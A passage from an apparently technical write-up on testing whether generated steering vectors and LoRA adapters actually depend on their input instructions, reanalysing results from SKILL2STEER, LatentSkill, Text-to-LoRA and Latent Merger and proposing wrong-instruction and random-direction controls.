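7. **Decide what counts as a pass before looking at the results.** For example, the controller might have to match the fixed prompt's concept score, lose no more than two points on any general test, and cause no detectable rise in harmful answers.

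Detecting a change in how often the model answers harmful requests takes a large sample. If the unsteered model answers 4% of them and the steered model answers 8%, a test needs about 550 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A test with 100 requests would usually miss it.

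## Checking that the instruction causes the effect

A controller can pass many of the tests in the previous section while generating nearly the same intervention for every instruction. If one habit, such as looking things up before answering, helps with every test question, the controller can learn to produce that habit whatever the instruction is.

Average accuracy can't show whether a controller's improvement depends on the instruction. Suppose a test has two instructions with 100 questions each, and the frozen model gets 40% right on both sets. Controller A produces a different edit for each instruction, and each edit raises accuracy to 50% on that instruction's questions but has no effect on the others. Controller B always produces the same edit, which raises accuracy to 50% on all the questions. Both controllers average 50%. If a tester swaps the instructions between the two sets, A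 falls to 40% and B stays at 50%.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to correct a model by editing the instruction. With controller B, deleting a harmful line or adding a safety rule would change nothing. Testing on held-out instructions wouldn't expose the problem, because B's edit works equally well for those.

Some benchmarks reveal when a controller ignores the instruction and makes the same edit every time, but benchmarks that only count correct answers do not. In AxBench, each instruction calls for a different concept, so a constant edit scores close to 0. FLAS also scored close to 0 when Jin and colleagues removed its cross-attention to the instruction.

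### How SKILL2STEER compiles a document

Li and Chen looked for this problem in their own system, SKILL2STEER. It turns a skill document, which tells an agent how to search, when to stop and how to answer, into low-rank activation shifts for a frozen Qwen3-8B:

1. The system appends 16 learned memory tokens to the document, and the frozen model processes both. The memory tokens' activations at all 36 layers form a summary of the document.
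2. A four-layer transformer mixes this summary across layers and positions. For each layer it outputs 16 vectors, of which eight become the rows of a matrix D and eight become the columns of a matrix U.
3. While the agent works, each block's output *h* becomes *h* + αUσ(D*h*). Here σ is a smooth nonlinear function, and the strength α is 0.01 during training. The agent's prompt doesn't contain the document.

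Training has two stages. In the first, as in SHINE's pretraining, the generator produces shifts from all or part of a skill document, and the frozen model has to use them to write out the whole document. In the second, the generator receives a skill document, and the loss is the cross-entropy on an expert's recorded actions.

The first-stage loss is low only if the shifts carry the content of the particular document. The second stage has no such requirement, because if the experts search before answering under every skill, a single shift that causes searching lowers the loss for all the skills.

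The SearchQA test has 3,125 questions from seven datasets. The agent takes up to four steps per question, and each step is either a search that returns three Wikipedia passages or a final answer. SKILL2STEER's answers matched the reference exactly for 37.9% of questions, compared with 28.1% for the frozen model.

The real gain is probably smaller. The frozen model's scores are identical to those in an earlier paper on every dataset, so Li and Chen seem to have copied them. In their own runs without the shift, the model scored 38.5% on single-hop questions, which need one fact, and 25.2% on multi-hop questions, which combine several. The earlier paper's scores were 37.0% and 21.5%. The overall gain over Li and Chen's own runs is about six points.

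The shift mainly changed how the agent worked. On single-hop questions, the unsteered model wrote an average of 2,238 characters per step and often answered without searching. With the shift, the model wrote 45 characters per step and searched first on 99.9% of questions.

### Wrong documents and random directions

Li and Chen then replaced the skill document with a wrong one from the same domain or a different one. They also averaged the matrices the generator produced for nine skills and used the average for every question. The table gives exact-match scores on the 1,500 single-hop questions.

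| Shift | Exact match (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 38.5 |
| From the right document | 46.6 |
| From a wrong document, same domain | 46.3 |
| From a wrong document, different domain | 47.9 |
| Average over nine skills | 47.1 |

The right document had no advantage over the wrong ones. Li and Chen say the scores for right and wrong documents differ by less than repeated runs do, but their only rerun differed from the original by 0.3 points, while the document scores span 1.6 points. For the averaged shift, they report a statistical test that supports the stronger claim that it performs within two points of the separate shifts. They don't report this test for the wrong documents.

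Averaging low-rank matrices one by one can cancel them out, as it would for the two earlier adapters that differed only in their minus signs. The average worked here, so the matrices for the nine skills were probably already similar.

Li and Chen replaced the shift with a random one of equal size to test whether any disturbance of that size would stop the model from rambling. They ran this control on 600 single-hop questions, where the unsteered model scores 40.5%, so these figures can't be compared with those above.

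| Shift | Exact match (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 40.5 |
| From the right document | 46.5 |
| From another skill, same domain | 46.0 |
| Averaged | 45.8 |
| Random, first run | 37.3 |
| Random, second run | 40.2 |

Random shifts gave no gain, so the learned direction matters even though the choice of document doesn't. Adding noise up to about twice the size of the trained shift lowered the score by less than one point. Both results are consistent with the fact that a random vector in 4,096 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so it neither supplies the useful direction nor cancels it.

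Li and Chen conclude that the shift carries a general habit, and that any skill document resembling the training documents can trigger it. They report the same pattern for LoRA adapters, which would mean the type of intervention isn't the cause.

### One habit, switched on and off

The same tendency may explain how SKILL2STEER responds to changes in strength. The table again covers the 1,500 single-hop questions and gives the strength relative to its value in training.

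| Relative strength | Exact match (%) | Characters per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 38.5 | 2,238 |
| 0.25 | 37.5 | 2,247 |
| 0.5 | 34.1 | 2,315 |
| 1 | 46.6 | 45 |
| 1.5 | 22.2 | 5,790 |

Li and Chen describe the strength as a threshold that switches a mode on. The jump between 0.5 and 1 is large, but they tested nothing in between, so the change could also be steep and continuous. They also trained at a single strength, so training did not push the generator to produce shifts that work at others. FLAS, which was trained at many flow times, responded much more gradually.

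On multi-hop questions, the agent scored 25.7% with the shift on throughout, barely above the 25.2% it scored without the shift. Removing the shift after the first retrieval step raised the score to 30.0%. The agent still started with a short search, but then went back to writing 2,400 to 2,700 characters per step, which let it combine facts. On single-hop questions, early removal lowered the score from 46.6% to 45.8%, since most of these questions take only two steps and require little reasoning.

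### Why one kind of task can't settle the matter

Searching first and answering briefly helps with nearly every SearchQA question, so a controller can do just as well there without using the document. Many instructions have no useful behavior in common. For example, no single edit can make a model write formally for one user and casually for another. Li and Chen acknowledge that they tested only one task family and one model, and that the document may matter more where skills differ in factual content.

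Charakorn and colleagues got a very different result with Text-to-LoRA. They trained one version to reproduce existing adapters for nine benchmarks, then tested it with different descriptions. New descriptions of the right benchmark gave an average accuracy of 72.2%. Descriptions of other tasks gave 51.4%, which is worse than using no adapter. This version could reach a low training loss only by distinguishing the nine descriptions, because each had its own target adapter.

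Random strings of characters gave 63.5%, which is better than no adapter. Some of the gain therefore didn't require a meaningful description even here.

### Structure in LatentSkill's adapters

*LatentSkill* (2026) reports more favorable results for generated skills. Its generator has SHINE's architecture and produces rank-8 LoRA adapters for Qwen3-8B. Its developers trained the generator on about 171,000 skill documents and then on 737 recorded tasks, which covered only five household skills and three search skills. With the generated adapters, Qwen3-8B completed 74.3% and 69.4% of tasks on ALFWorld's two test sets, compared with 52.9% and 56.0% when the same skill was in the prompt. These tests always supplied the right skill.

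The paper argues that the adapters have a meaningful geometry. After the first training stage, adapters for skills in the same domain had an average cosine similarity of 0.982, compared with 0.910 for skills from different domains. The adapters do group by domain, but they are also all very similar. If each adapter were the sum of a shared part and a separate part perpendicular to all the others, a cosine of 0.910 would mean that the shared part made up 91% of the adapter's squared length. Both similarities rose in the second stage.

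The paper also reports graded control. As the strength rose from 0, average success on the first test set climbed from 43.6% to 74.3% at a strength of 0.6, then fell to 22.9% at 1.2. This gradual rise may be consistent with SKILL2STEER's threshold. ALFWorld has six types of task with different best strengths, so the average could rise smoothly even if each type had a sharp threshold. Neither curve shows whether the instruction matters, since any useful edit can be made stronger or weaker.

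Another experiment combined the adapter for examining an object under a lamp ("Look") with one for moving an object ("Pick") and tested the result on 31 Look tasks. It included a wrong-instruction control, although the paper doesn't call it that.

| Adapter | Look tasks completed, out of 31 |
| --- | --- |
| Look | 21 |
| Pick | 19 |
| Look and Pick added together | 20 |
| Generated from both texts joined | 19 |
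| Assembled from parts | 25 |

The last method splits the two documents into sections, generates an adapter for each section, and includes each shared section only once. It did best, but the sample is small. In the paper's main results, the success rate on the Look tasks is equivalent to 24 out of 31, compared with 21 here. That gap is larger than the difference between the right adapter and the wrong one.

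*LatentSkill* also tested altered versions of the skill documents. Average success on ALFWorld was 74.3% with the original documents, 74.3% with the formatting removed, and 67.9% with paraphrased versions. The paper takes the unchanged score without formatting as a sign that the adapters capture the meaning of the text. But a generator that ignored the text would also score the same with or without formatting, so the test needs a wrong document for comparison.

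### Documents whose content does matter

In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how similar generated adapters are when the documents contain facts instead of skills. They used SHINE and Doc-to-LoRA to generate adapters for 500 passages, and trained other adapters directly on the passages. The directly trained adapters were almost perpendicular to one another, with average cosines of 0.001 to 0.025.

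They then used a small trained network to combine the documents' internal representations, so that the generator produced one adapter for a group of documents. The table compares this merged adapter with each document's own adapter, using the same word-overlap score (F1) as before.

| | Doc-to-LoRA, Gemma-2-2B | SHINE, Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average cosine between passages | 0.144 | 0.888 |
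| F1, no adapter | 10.6 | 5.0 |
| F1, each document's own adapter | 68.0 | 54.8 |
| F1, 20 documents merged | 15.1 | 24.2 |
| F1, 50 documents merged | 13.0 | 21.5 |

SHINE's adapters were almost as similar across passages as LatentSkill's were across domains, yet merging 20 documents lost most of the benefit. The small part of each adapter that differs between documents must therefore contain many of the facts. Neither high cosine similarity between adapters nor separate clusters of them shows whether a controller uses the differences between its inputs.

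These results are compatible with Li and Chen's. A single shift can work for all of SearchQA because the same habit helps on all its questions, whereas 20 passages contain different facts that must all fit in one small adapter. Even the merged adapters did better than no adapter, by 16.5 points for SHINE with 50 documents. Some of that gain may come from a general habit such as giving short answers. Testing an adapter made from an unrelated passage would show whether it does.

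### Controls to run

A tester can separate the instruction's effect from a general gain by changing the instruction while keeping the prompts, steering strength and scoring the same.

| Control | How to make it | What it means if it does as well as the right instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong instruction | Pair each prompt with an instruction meant for another | The gain doesn't depend on what the instruction asks for |
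| Opposite instruction | Ask for casual language instead of formal | The controller responds to the topic but not to the request |
| Empty instruction | Supply no text, or random characters | The controller's default edit produces the gain |
| Averaged instruction | Average the interventions for many other instructions | One stored intervention could replace the controller |
| Random direction | Use a random vector of equal length at each edited position | Any disturbance of that size has the effect |

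The test instructions should conflict with each other. Otherwise a wrong instruction may suit the prompt nearly as well as the right one, as in SearchQA. It also helps to score each answer against both the prompt's own instruction and the one the controller received. An answer that follows the wrong instruction is good evidence of control, even though it fails the original task.

The average should exclude the correct instruction. The tester can average steering vectors directly, but for adapters should average the products BA, not A and B separately. The tester should also run the random control several times, because Li and Chen's two runs differed by 2.8 points.

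Suppose the frozen model scores 40% on its own and 39% when steered in a random direction. It scores 46% to 47% with an empty instruction, a wrong instruction or the averaged intervention, and 55% with the right instruction. About 7 of the 15 points gained would then come from an effect that doesn't depend on the instruction, and 8 from the instruction itself. If the model also scored 47% with the right instruction, the developers could store the averaged intervention and discard the hypernetwork.
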